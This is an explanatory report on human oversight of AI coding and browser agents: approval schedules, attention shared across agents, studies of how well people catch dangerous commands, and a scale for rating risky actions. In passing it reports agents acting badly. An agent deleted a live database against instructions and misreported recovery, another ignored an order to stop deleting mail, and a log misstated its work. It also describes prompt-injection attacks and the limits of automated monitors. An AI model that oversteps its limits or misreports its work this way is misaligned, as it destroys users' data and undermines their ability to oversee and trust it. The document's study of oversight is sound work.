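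Confirmation schedules designed to save time can miss irreversible steps more often as agents improve. In Zhou and colleagues' model, an agent that gets 99% of steps right is checked only at the end, after any irreversible step has been taken. Yet a step like the earlier branch deletion, with an expected loss of six minutes, can justify a one-minute check. Zhou and colleagues suggest studying mandatory checks on high-stakes actions, regardless of the agent's estimated accuracy. Yan and colleagues' controller sets only the probability of a handover in a given period, so it can't guarantee an emergency stop. They note that critical incidents may need an immediate override.

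Deciding which steps are irreversible takes some care. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's own context, which software can always roll back, from the outside world, which it can restore only in part. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring something exactly:

- There is a complete record of the earlier state.
- The person or agent responsible can restore it without anyone else's permission.
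- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

A backup can satisfy the first condition. *Parallax* (2026) proposes saving a copy automatically before an agent overwrites or deletes anything, and requiring human approval for irreversible actions that affect outside systems, such as sending an email. If the coding agent saved every branch before deleting it, correcting a mistaken deletion could often wait until the next scheduled check. But the backup has to cover all the consequences, and *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that reverting a local file does not retract a release.

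A long gap between checks can also make a mistake harder to undo. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring a saved file brought back the original text but erased changes that someone else had made since.

Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools that agents use into five classes, from those that only read information to those whose effects can't be undone. When one of the researchers reviewed 148 of the ratings with help from an AI, only 75 matched the original list. Many of the differences concerned who might see a change and who could reverse it, so a team needs to answer these questions for its own systems.

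The agent's own opinion is not a safe substitute for human confirmation. Yan and colleagues recount that in July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite repeated instructions restricting changes, then wrongly reported that the data could not be recovered.

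## How should one person's attention be divided among many agents?

A confirmation schedule for one agent assumes that the user is free whenever the agent stops. Someone who supervises several agents may still be helping one when another calls. The caller's wait depends mainly on the share of the person's time that all the calls take up together.

### An operator with 2% of the watch to spare

The Aegis sailors that McFarlane and Latorella describe received an alert every 11.5 seconds. At the midpoints of the recorded handling times, nine in ten alerts took 7.5 seconds and the rest took 45, so the average alert took:

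0.9 × 7.5 + 0.1 × 45 = 11.25 seconds

That takes up about 98% of the sailor's time. The shortest recorded handling times would take up 65%, and the longest 130%.

A sailor with a 98% load can keep up on average but will often be far behind. Alerts come in bursts, and some take six times as long as others. During a lull, the sailor can't get ahead by handling alerts that haven't arrived yet. After a burst, only 2% of the time is left for catching up. If alerts arrive at random, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait before the sailor gets to one:

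average wait = λ × E[S²] / (2 × (1 − ρ))

- λ is the average number of alerts per second.
- E[S²] is the average of the squared handling times, which gives extra weight to long alerts.
- ρ is the load.

As the load approaches 100%, 1 − ρ approaches zero and the wait grows without limit. For the Aegis mixture of alerts, the formula gives:

| One alert every | Load | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 22.5 seconds | 50% | 11 seconds |
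| 15 seconds | 75% | 34 seconds |
| 12.5 seconds | 90% | 1 minute 41 seconds |
| 11.5 seconds | 98% | 8 minutes 26 seconds |

Removing 8% of the alerts, so that one came every 12.5 seconds, would cut the average wait by about 80%. These calculations assume a long watch at a steady rate, and nobody measured the waits. At a load of 130%, the backlog would keep growing, and after an hour the sailor would be 18 minutes behind.

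The order in which sailors handle alerts matters more when the queue is long, but the Aegis system did not let them choose that order. The console displayed the top three alerts, and the review button always opened the top one, which might not be the alert that had just sounded the buzzer. McFarlane and Latorella warn that operators under heavy stress may stop using the alert tool. They would then miss critical alerts along with routine ones.

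### How many robots can one operator run?

Robotics researchers estimate the limit from two quantities. Neglect time is how long an operator can leave a robot alone before its performance falls too far. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it working properly again. Together they give the fan-out, the largest number of robots that one person can run:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

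A coding agent that works for 20 minutes and then needs four minutes of a developer's time has a fan-out of 24/4, or six. The robots in *Plan or not* (2014) needed far more attention. In a search-and-rescue task, a robot that could plan had a fan-out of 2.30, so by the formula it took up about 43% of the operator's time. A robot that could not plan had a fan-out of 1.66 and took up about 60%.

Fan-out is a ceiling. A developer could keep six agents working only if each one called just as the developer finished with another. In practice, calls overlap. An agent that has paused for an answer sends no more requests, so the queue can't grow forever as it could on Aegis, but the agents in it do nothing. If the working and answering times in the example vary randomly around their averages, queueing theory gives:

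| Agents | Developer's time spent on them | Average wait for the developer | Agents working at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 47% | 1.5 minutes | 2.4 |
| 6 | 81% | 5.7 minutes | 4.0 |
| 10 | 98% | 17 minutes | 4.9 |

Going from six agents to ten adds less than one working agent and uses up almost all the developer's remaining time. However many agents there are, the developer can give only 15 four-minute answers an hour, which is enough to keep five of them working.

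Some robots need much less help. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) uses trials with a single robot to estimate how much of one operator's time several robots would take. A robot handling test tubes ran for 1,365 seconds and needed 42 seconds of help, so ten of them would take up 30.8% of the operator's time. On the easiest of the four tasks, ten robots would take up 8.5%. According to the paper, these averages don't limit how many robots can call at once. If the ten test-tube robots needed help independently, roughly one call in four would come while another robot also needed the operator.

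When two robots are waiting, the operator has to choose which to help first. If every call takes equally long and only the operator can deal with it, it is best to start with the robot whose delay does the most harm per minute. The choice is harder when robots move through different tasks and may get stuck at any of them. Calculating the best plan for the whole group soon becomes impractical, because the number of possible situations grows exponentially with the number of robots.

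*Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance* (Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2021) instead uses a priority score called the Whittle index. If the operator charged for help, a robot's index would be the price at which getting help now was as good as going without. The operator helps the robots with the highest indices. Each index depends only on that robot's own state, which keeps the calculation manageable, and the results were close to optimal in the paper's simulations.

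### When an agent can look for the answer itself

AI agents complicate the choice because they may not need the person at all. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of two coding agents with questions for the same person. The first has to total each day's sales but doesn't know which time zone determines when the day starts. The second is writing a checkout page and needs to know whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Such answers may already be in a project's tests or its record of past issues, and an agent may have other work to do while it waits.

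In their model, time is divided into equal periods. In each period, an agent can search the records for the missing information or do work that doesn't depend on it. It can also send the person one question per task. The person is available in some periods and answers at most one question in each. After asking, the agent can keep searching, and it withdraws the question if it finds the answer first. A central controller makes all these decisions, including which agent's question the person answers.

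Earlier models often combine the costs of interrupting someone into a single figure, but this one charges for four things separately:

- w is the cost of each period in which a task remains unfinished.
- c is the cost of one search.
- κ is the cost of notifying the person that there is a question.
- η is the cost of the person's time in answering it.

A withdrawn question therefore costs κ but not η.

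Each failed search makes the next one less promising. If p is the probability that the records contain the answer, and α is the chance that one search finds it when it is there, the chance of success after k failures is:

q(k) = p × α × (1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p × (1 − α)^k)

With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the chance is 30% for the first search, 21% for the second and 4% for the fifth.

Suppose the agent has no other work, has already asked, and is waiting for a person who is available in a share a of all periods. Another search is worthwhile if:

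q(k) × (η + w/a) > c

The average wait for the person is 1/a periods, so the bracketed term equals what a successful search would save. Wang and colleagues set w and η to 1, a to 0.5 and c to 0.1. The bracketed term is then 3, and the agent should search as long as the chance of success is above 1 in 30, which it is for the first five searches.

Before the agent has asked, a successful search also saves the cost of notifying the person. The number of failures the agent should accept before asking therefore rises with κ:

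| Cost of notifying the person (κ) | Failed searches before asking |
|---|---|
| 1.5 or less | 0 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 8 | 3 |
| 60 | 6 |

When a notification causes little disruption, the agent should ask immediately and search while it waits. When κ is 60, it should search a sixth time before asking, although it would stop after five searches if it had already sent the question.

### Why an agent with other work may ask sooner

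An agent with other work to do might seem to have less reason to ask, since it can stay busy while it looks for the answer. Wang and colleagues prove that the opposite can be true. In their example, w, κ and η are all 1, a search costs 0.1, and the person is available half the time. There is a 50% chance that the records contain the answer, and one search settles whether they do. Their formulas give these expected costs:

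| | Search first | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| No other work | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period of other work | 3.60 | 3.55 |

An agent with nothing else to do should search, because it gains nothing by waiting. An agent with other work can do that work while the person answers, whereas searching would delay that work by one period. Asking first raises the probability that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%.

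This depends on the agent being able to withdraw the question. If it had to stop searching once it asked, asking first would cost 4.00, so it should search first. With withdrawal, the lowest total cost falls from 3.60 to 3.55. Delay costs fall by 0.75 and search costs by 0.05, while notification costs rise by 0.50 and answering costs rise by 0.25 because the person answers more questions.

A slightly higher interruption cost would reverse the decision. If κ were 1.2 instead of 1, the cost would be 3.70 for searching first and 3.75 for asking first. A company that underestimates how much a notification disrupts someone's concentration could therefore set its agents to ask too early.

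Wang and colleagues also tested cases in which agents could search repeatedly. Adding a unit of other work raised the expected number of answers in at least 88% of the settings. Letting agents withdraw questions lowered the total cost in every setting, including the 19% to 40% where it raised the number of answers. The number of questions is therefore a poor measure of how well agents use a person's time.

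### A third task reverses the order

A priority index gives each task a score that doesn't depend on the other tasks. Wang and colleagues show that no such score always identifies the right question when agents can search. Their example has three tasks with no other work left, and a person who can answer one question per period.

| Task | Cost of delay per period | Chance that a search finds the answer |
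|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

Notifying the person and answering cost 0.05 each, and a search costs 0.01. With only A and B, the controller can have the person answer one while the other agent searches:

- Answer A first: 5 for delay in the first period, 0.11 for the question and the search, and a 90% chance that B will still need an answer, which would cost 1.10. The total is 6.10.
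- Answer B first: 5 for delay, 0.11 for the question and the search, and a 25% chance that A will still need an answer, which would cost 4.10. The total is about 6.14.

With only A and B waiting, the person should answer A, the urgent task, first. Adding C changes the expected totals to 7.65 for answering A first and 7.36 for answering B first, so B should now go first because its total is lower. C can't be resolved without the person. If the person answers A, there is a 90% chance that both B and C will still be waiting, whereas answering B gives A's agent a 75% chance of finding its own answer, which would leave the person free for C.

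Choosing the wrong task adds only 0.6% to the cost when there are two tasks and about 4% when there are three. An index can therefore still work well in practice, especially for robots that cannot solve their own problems.

### The price of sharing a person

To choose well, the controller has to allow for the delay that each question causes elsewhere. Calculating this exactly is impractical for a large group, so Wang and colleagues calculate it for two tasks at a time. The pairwise price of shared attention is:

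Δᵢⱼ = Vᵢⱼ − Vᵢ − Vⱼ

Let Vᵢⱼ be the lowest expected cost of tasks i and j when they share one person, and let Vᵢ and Vⱼ be their lowest expected costs when each has its own person. Suppose two agents cannot continue without an answer, their delays cost 4 and 1 per period, and their manager is available half the time. The manager should first answer the agent whose delay costs 4. The other agent then waits two extra periods on average, so sharing the manager raises the expected cost by Vᵢⱼ − Vᵢ − Vⱼ = 1 × 2 = 2.

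Their method, the Pairwise Coordination Policy, estimates the future cost of a group of tasks by adding the cost of each task alone and an additional cost for each pair. In every period, it chooses the plan with the lowest estimated total. The method is optimal when no more than two tasks lack information. When no search can succeed, Wang and colleagues prove that the method's total cost is at most twice the optimum.

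Comparing tasks in pairs can miss a bottleneck that involves three or more. If the person is always available and the agents have plenty of other work, any two agents can get their answers in time, so the penalty for every pair is zero. But ten agents might still run out of work before the person has reached them all. Wang and colleagues partly address this by having the person answer a question immediately whenever answering and postponing look equally good. In their tests, the method's worst result was 1.87% above the optimum with this rule and 15.2% above it without the rule.

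### 864 simulated cases and a procurement team

The tests covered 864 groups of three or four tasks, small enough to calculate the best possible result for comparison.

| Rule | Average cost above the optimum | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise Coordination Policy | 0.07% | 1.87% |
| Weigh searching against asking for each task as if it had its own person | 1.24% | 21.0% |
| Always ask, costliest delay first | 30.9% | 236.2% |
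| Search once, then ask | 43.1% | 138.3% |
| Always ask, in random order | 58.8% | 330.9% |

The pairwise method reduced costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with the three simple rules. Most of that gain came from weighing searching against asking for each task, since a rule that did only this was nearly as good. Adding a price for shared attention to that rule reduced costs by a further 1.1% on average. In a separate set of simulations, the advantage grew from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48.

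Wang and colleagues then had language-model agents carry out four purchases at a time. Each agent had four suppliers to choose from and had to pick the cheapest one that could deliver by a deadline. The deadline was missing from its instructions, but the agent could extract quotes and calculate costs without it. A search returned six documents that might include the deadline, along with decoys such as old drafts and requirements for other purchases. A script played the manager and always gave the right answer.

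| Manager available | Cost of a search | Pairwise method | Each task alone | Always ask | Search once, then ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.1 | 12.6 | 12.9 | 13.4 | 20.1 |
| Always | 1.5 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 25.3 |
| 25% of the time | 0.1 | 31.5 | 33.1 | 42.1 | 44.5 |
| 25% of the time | 1.5 | 40.3 | 46.6 | 46.6 | 45.4 |

Accounting for shared attention made a substantial difference only when the manager was rarely available and searching had a high cost. A search with a cost of 1.5 and a 24% chance of success wasn't worthwhile for any agent alone, so no agent searched under the "each task alone" rule. Under the pairwise method, agents searched 3.6 times per group, because each success also freed the manager for the other agents. This method saved 11.2% on average, but results varied widely across the ten groups in each setting. The model's predicted saving was 9.4%.

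The agents extracted every quote correctly, chose the right supplier every time and were never fooled by a decoy. The differences in cost therefore came entirely from when they searched and asked. Real records may be harder to interpret, and an agent that accepted an outdated deadline would stop searching and never ask.

### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that every answer is correct, so a task counts as resolved even if a tired manager approves the wrong deadline. It also rules out acting on a guess, although an agent could often make a low-risk guess and redo the work if it was wrong.

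The controller needs estimates of how likely the records are to contain an answer, how well searches work and how often the person is available. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of errors in these estimates. The pairwise method's average result stayed within 0.74% of the optimum, but its worst result was 10.3% worse than the optimum. When the estimate of the person's availability was too low, ignoring the penalty for using shared attention worked slightly better than including it.

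Answering questions doesn't tire the person in this model. The hundredth notification burdens them no more than the first, and they are just as likely to be available afterwards. In the bother models that Cohen's group developed, each request is more of a burden when others have come before it, and a similar term could raise κ after a busy hour. People may also become less careful as requests accumulate, and changing κ wouldn't account for that.

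The person's availability is also random in every period, whereas real supervisors often sit down and answer several questions in a row. Wang and colleagues note that agents should then have their questions ready when a session starts. This resembles bundling messages into one alert, and the person would be interrupted once for several answers.

### People who already run several agents

Most people who use AI agents don't yet face this problem. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) counted how many agents each user of OpenAI's Codex ran at once during one week in June 2026. About two thirds of users outside OpenAI never ran more than one at once, and most of the others never exceeded two. Among OpenAI's own workers, only 10.7% kept to one agent, while 28.6% ran five or more at once at some point. Those workers know the tools well and can use them without limit,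 so their usage isn't typical now but may become common.

For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people at Microsoft who regularly ran several coding agents. Most ran two to four at once, and three was the most common number. They had typically started running agents in parallel to fill the time spent waiting for one to finish. One participant, who ran five or six, was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine".

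Clarification questions and errors needed immediate attention, but participants missed them more reliably than any other signal. An agent might wait a long time with a question nobody had noticed. A better rule for ordering questions wouldn't help then, because the person doesn't know any are waiting. Participants also kept agents on separate parts of a project so that their changes wouldn't conflict. One participant found that reconciling overlapping work took longer than doing the tasks one after another would have.

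Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced. Wilmers and colleagues call human attention the bottleneck and describe employees building tools to monitor their agents. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* that agents waiting for human input accounted for 80% of the delays in Claude sessions.

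These delays may matter less than they seem to. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the Anthropic study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy is important to the business. In the queueing model, an idle agent is a problem only if w is high, meaning that somebody needs its result soon. A company that tried to keep every agent working would use up its employees' scarce attention to save agent time, which may be cheap.

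Better tools can help a person follow more agents. Long and colleagues built a dashboard that planned which tasks could run in parallel, summarized each agent's progress and flagged agents that needed an answer. Sixteen developers worked on two sets of six small programming tasks, one with the dashboard and one without, for up to 20 minutes each.

| | Without the dashboard | With the dashboard |
|---|---|---|
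| Tasks completed | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |

Participants completed tasks 63% faster and said keeping track of the agents took less effort. But they did not feel significantly more in control, or more successful at redirecting an agent that had gone wrong. The test also left out reviewing and merging the code, so participants spent no time checking the extra work.

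## Do people examine what AI agents ask them to approve?

The models of shared attention assume that people answer an agent's questions correctly. To answer an approval request correctly, a person must read the command, work out what it would do, and refuse it if it is harmful. If people rarely do this, the reviewer detection rate is low and the requests interrupt them for little benefit.

Claude Code's approval requests show the exact command or edit. The tool doesn't ask before reading or searching files, but Anthropic says developers in Manual mode can still face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, asks when it needs to leave its sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit the project and run local commands freely. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample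 of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 720 of which needed to leave the sandbox. Under manual approval, the agent would have stopped for a person at about one action in 14, often for routine steps such as a network request or a short Python script.

### How users respond to the prompts

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of these prompts, but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for whole tasks.

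Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without approval. Anthropic says that 5% allow every command and another 43% allow anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with rules, so either about half or about a quarter of users could have a very broad rule. At some point, 62% of users had bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

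Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI let it run any command beginning with "python" without asking. One person had a standing rule that let Codex launch another copy of itself with its safeguards off.

Because of these workarounds, the 97% covers only the requests that still reach a person. A developer who has allowed all Python commands, for example, never sees a prompt for one.

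### What an approval rate can't show

A high approval rate, like doctors' override rates, doesn't show whether people refuse the right requests. Users might approve most requests because they aren't paying attention, or because they check each one and their agents rarely propose anything bad.

A reviewer can approve almost every request and still be good at detecting overreaching actions. OpenAI's automated reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it receives, a higher share than Claude Code's users do, yet it refused 90.3% of the overreaching actions in synthetic tests.

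The rejection rate for plans is ambiguous too. People who reject 39% of plans are evidently reading at least some of them, but they may just want the work done another way. Rates also vary between systems. HULA requires engineers to approve a coding plan before work starts, and they approved 82% of the plans it generated, according to *Waypoint* (2026), which adds that approval alone doesn't establish how carefully anyone reviewed a plan.

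To measure detection, a researcher has to know which requests are dangerous, and the simplest way to know is to plant one.

### A planted command in 1,053 sessions

Anthropic tested whether people examine permission prompts by hiring 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text had changed, so approving it did no damage.

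The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two stopped, which is enough to fill in the rest of this table:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

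The testers would have added very little as a second check after auto mode. They caught six of the 116 commands it allowed, which would have raised the total stopped from 937 to 943.

Detection also fell as sessions went on. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's detection rate stayed flat.

In the branch-deletion example, a two-minute request was worth making only if the developer would stop at least one in three bad commands. At a detection rate of 13.6%, the request would save about 49 seconds on average, which is less than the two minutes it takes.

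### How far the result can be trusted

Anthropic published the study in the article announcing that auto mode would become the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The article doesn't list the planted commands, so readers can't check the company's claim that they were clearly dangerous.

The testers had less reason than most developers to be careful, since a mistake could not destroy anything they owned. Because their project was invented, they also had fewer intentions of their own to compare with a command. A developer's main advantage over an automated check is knowing what they meant. In an earlier article, Anthropic examined dangerous actions that auto mode had let through and found that auto mode had usually detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) is the best judge of whether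 they wanted the agent to overwrite the project's history.

Each tester saw only one planted danger, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. Unless the command's timing was random, testers who had already gone through 50 prompts may have been faster clickers from the start. Fatigue is still probably the main explanation, but the published figures can't separate its effect from differences between testers.

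Auto mode's 89% may also be too high. When Anthropic tested it on 52 overreaching actions from real sessions, it stopped 83%. Some of those actions were included because an employee had refused them, so people using the tool for real work do catch some dangerous actions.

These doubts matter more than sampling error, which is only about two percentage points either way. But even if developers on their own projects caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would catch less than half as many as auto mode.

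In a blog post the day after the announcement, Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't produce safe behaviour. But he pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past auto mode, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. He worried most about prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads. For example, a software package's directions for running its tests could include an ordinary-looking step that sends the user's data to an attacker.

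Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions on high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a piece of company marketing, a cloud engineer at one Anthropic customer, the payroll company Gusto, describes leaving auto mode to verify each step by hand when working on live systems. An engineer at another customer, the self-driving company Nuro, does the same before the agent posts comments on a colleague's code.

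The company gives this advice despite having just reported a detection rate of 13.6%. The testers' results don't show how well a developer would do after switching to manual review for one risky job, because that developer expects trouble and sees fewer prompts than someone who approves commands all day.

### When people expect danger

scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* offers rough evidence from a browser game in which players approved or refused a coding agent's commands under time pressure, knowing that some were threats. Over more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions, the average player caught about 66% of the threats.

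How often players missed a threat depended heavily on what the command looked like. They missed 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands, but 35% of those that tried to access things like stored passwords and keys. The most-missed threat was "npm run analyze", which 64.7% of players approved. That command runs whatever script the project has stored as "analyze", and in the game that script sent data to an outside server. Players could see the script in the agent's history just above the prompt.

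Caution also led players to refuse safe commands, such as one for clearing out old build files, which they refused 45% of the time. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while refusing no more than one in five safe commands.

Roughly a third of the commands in the game were threats, far more than any developer would meet at work. The players had also volunteered for a game about spotting threats. It's unsurprising, then, that they did better than Anthropic's testers, and the gap can't be attributed to any single difference.

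An experiment with no connection to an AI company suggests that expecting danger isn't always enough. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused each action themselves. For a second group, a language model let eight harmless actions through and sent them the other ten to decide. A third group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

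| | Every action | Automated review first | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

In the second group, seven in ten prompts were about something the user had not requested. People still approved 46% of those prompts. Removing the harmless prompts saved time, but there is no sign that it made people stricter about the rest.

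The third group did worst, mainly because people put off the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. All three groups reported feeling in control.

An approval in this study isn't necessarily a lapse. Nearly everyone let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, and many people would be glad of that help. The third group's answers before the task give better evidence of inconsistency. In 56 cases, a person who had said the assistant should never take a particular action was later asked to approve it, and in 24 of those cases the person did. Nobody's real money or messages were at stake, so people may have been more relaxed than they would be at home.

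### What developers say about their own habits

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Developers reported how often they approved each of seven types of action without close review. The share answering "often" or "very often" ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services. Overall, 64% gave one of those answers for at least one type of action.

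Among developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. This difference could easily be due to chance. Approving actions without close review is a problem even for developers who check the code carefully, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

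Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Of those aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more requests. But developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line lists of changes) were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to sensitive data without close review.

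The survey relies on self-reports, and people who click without thinking may not remember doing it. If the answers are accurate, most developers usually look closely at any given type of request, which is hard to reconcile with 86% of testers approving a dangerous command. Developers may take more care with their own projects or overestimate how closely they look.

### Looking closely and still missing the error

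Even people who examine an agent's work can miss its defects. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants supervised agents whose work contained hidden defects. The participants ran tests and looked over the agents' output, but did not run the specific check that would have revealed the problem. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although their success in finding defects varied widely.

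*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar with an agent that operates a web browser. Twelve employees of a large technology company used it for three tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In another task, a participant believed the agent's log, which said it had put three items in a shopping cart, but the cart held two.

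The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a further study, it helped people find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than people using the old display were. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process. Each study had only 12 people, so a modest gain in accuracy could have gone unnoticed. But a display could do harm if it makes people faster and more confident without making them more accurate.

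### Prompts, plans and watching

Step-by-step prompts show the user the exact action before it happens, but there are many of them, each with little context. A plan is presented once, in ordinary language, while the user can still change the whole approach. These differences probably explain much of why users rejected 39% of plans but 3% of prompts.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, tested four ways of supervising a web agent with 48 people. The agent took fewer problematic actions under the strategies built around a plan, but these strategies did not improve people's ability to step in and correct the problematic actions it did take as much. Chen and colleagues found that people intervened when they could tell that a moment called for judgement, not just because they had the controls to do so.

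A plan also leaves out details that may matter. If the coding agent's plan had included "delete old branches", the developer might have approved it while thinking only of the local ones. *Waypoint* describes interviews with experienced developers who sometimes treated the plan as a stand-in for the work. They assumed the agent had followed it, so that they could spend less time reviewing the code.

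The third option is to let the agent run and stop it when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users move toward this as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which the user interrupts the agent rises from 5% to about 9%. (A turn is one stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping.) Anthropic takes the increase in interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. It could also mean that experienced users supervise no more than before, but now interrupt to make corrections they used to make by refusing a prompt.

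Most interruptions seem to have little to do with danger. Anthropic lists five reasons for them, and none is to stop a harmful action. The most common was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. They cited a misunderstood task (65%) much more often than a risky or destructive command (34%).

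Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) found in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* that the developers they interviewed rarely monitored agents in real time and talked most about reviewing the results afterwards. This is understandable, since a developer who is watching an agent can't review a colleague's code in the meantime. A later review can catch a badly written function, but it can't stop an agent from deleting a branch.

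Watching can also fail when the person is paying full attention. Yan describes an AI safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting" and then saw it start deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox. The agent did not stop when told to. The instruction to confirm was only a sentence in the conversation, and nothing in the software blocked deletions that the researcher had not approved.

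## How can consequences and interruption costs be combined into a rule for approval?

A rule for approval needs to include the likelihood and size of the harm, the reviewer's detection rate and the interruption cost. Industrial alarm priorities cover only the harm. A reviewer who stops only 5% of dangerous commands can still be worth asking if a command could do enough damage, while one who stops 17% may not be worth asking about a small file edit.

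### What makes an agent's action dangerous?

Five properties account for most of the differences between agents' actions. The examples are mainly from the rules Anthropic wrote for auto mode.

| Property | Less dangerous | More dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Editing a file that version control can restore | Overwriting the history of a shared branch |
| Reach | Changing files in the project folder | Stopping jobs that belong to other people |
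| Size of the loss | Losing a scratch file | Losing rows from a live database |
| Exposure of secrets | Sending a password to the service it belongs to | Writing the password into a file |
| Clarity of the request | The user named the branch to delete | The user said "clean up old branches" |

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) calls reversibility the most important criterion because it "converts an error into a cost". It also considers whether an attacker could influence the action, whether something independent of the agent can verify it, and whether a person has time to review it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests using reversibility to distinguish between actions of the same type. Deleting a branch with a backup would then be treated differently from deleting one without.

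In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on its models, Anthropic found that only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. But irreversible actions aren't necessarily harmful. Nobody can unsend an email to a customer, yet the user presumably wanted to send most such emails.

How widely data spreads and whether it stays secret often depend on where it is sent. A routine upload of code to a team's private repository would be a leak if the repository were public. Auto mode therefore checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted before the upload runs.

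A request can also be clear about the goal but not about the means. Anthropic describes an agent that was supposed to set up read-only access to billing data and tried to use a role with full administrative control. To approve a dangerous action in auto mode, the user has to name what makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" is not enough to let the agent overwrite a branch's history, because the user hasn't said which branch. The approval normally covers one action.

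Reviewers may still disagree about what is dangerous. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model classify 125 actions in the roles of three reviewers. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 of them safe, and the "cautious" one called 45 safe. Human reviewers might agree more or less than these simulated ones, but a team should expect to argue about actions that are neither clearly safe nor clearly dangerous.

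### Two scales and a comparison of sessions

Anthropic used a language model to grade Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 on two scales from 0 to 10. The first measured the severity of harm:

- 0 is a fully reversible action in the local workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file.
- 7 is production-level harm, such as deleting rows from a production database.
- 10 is irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code.

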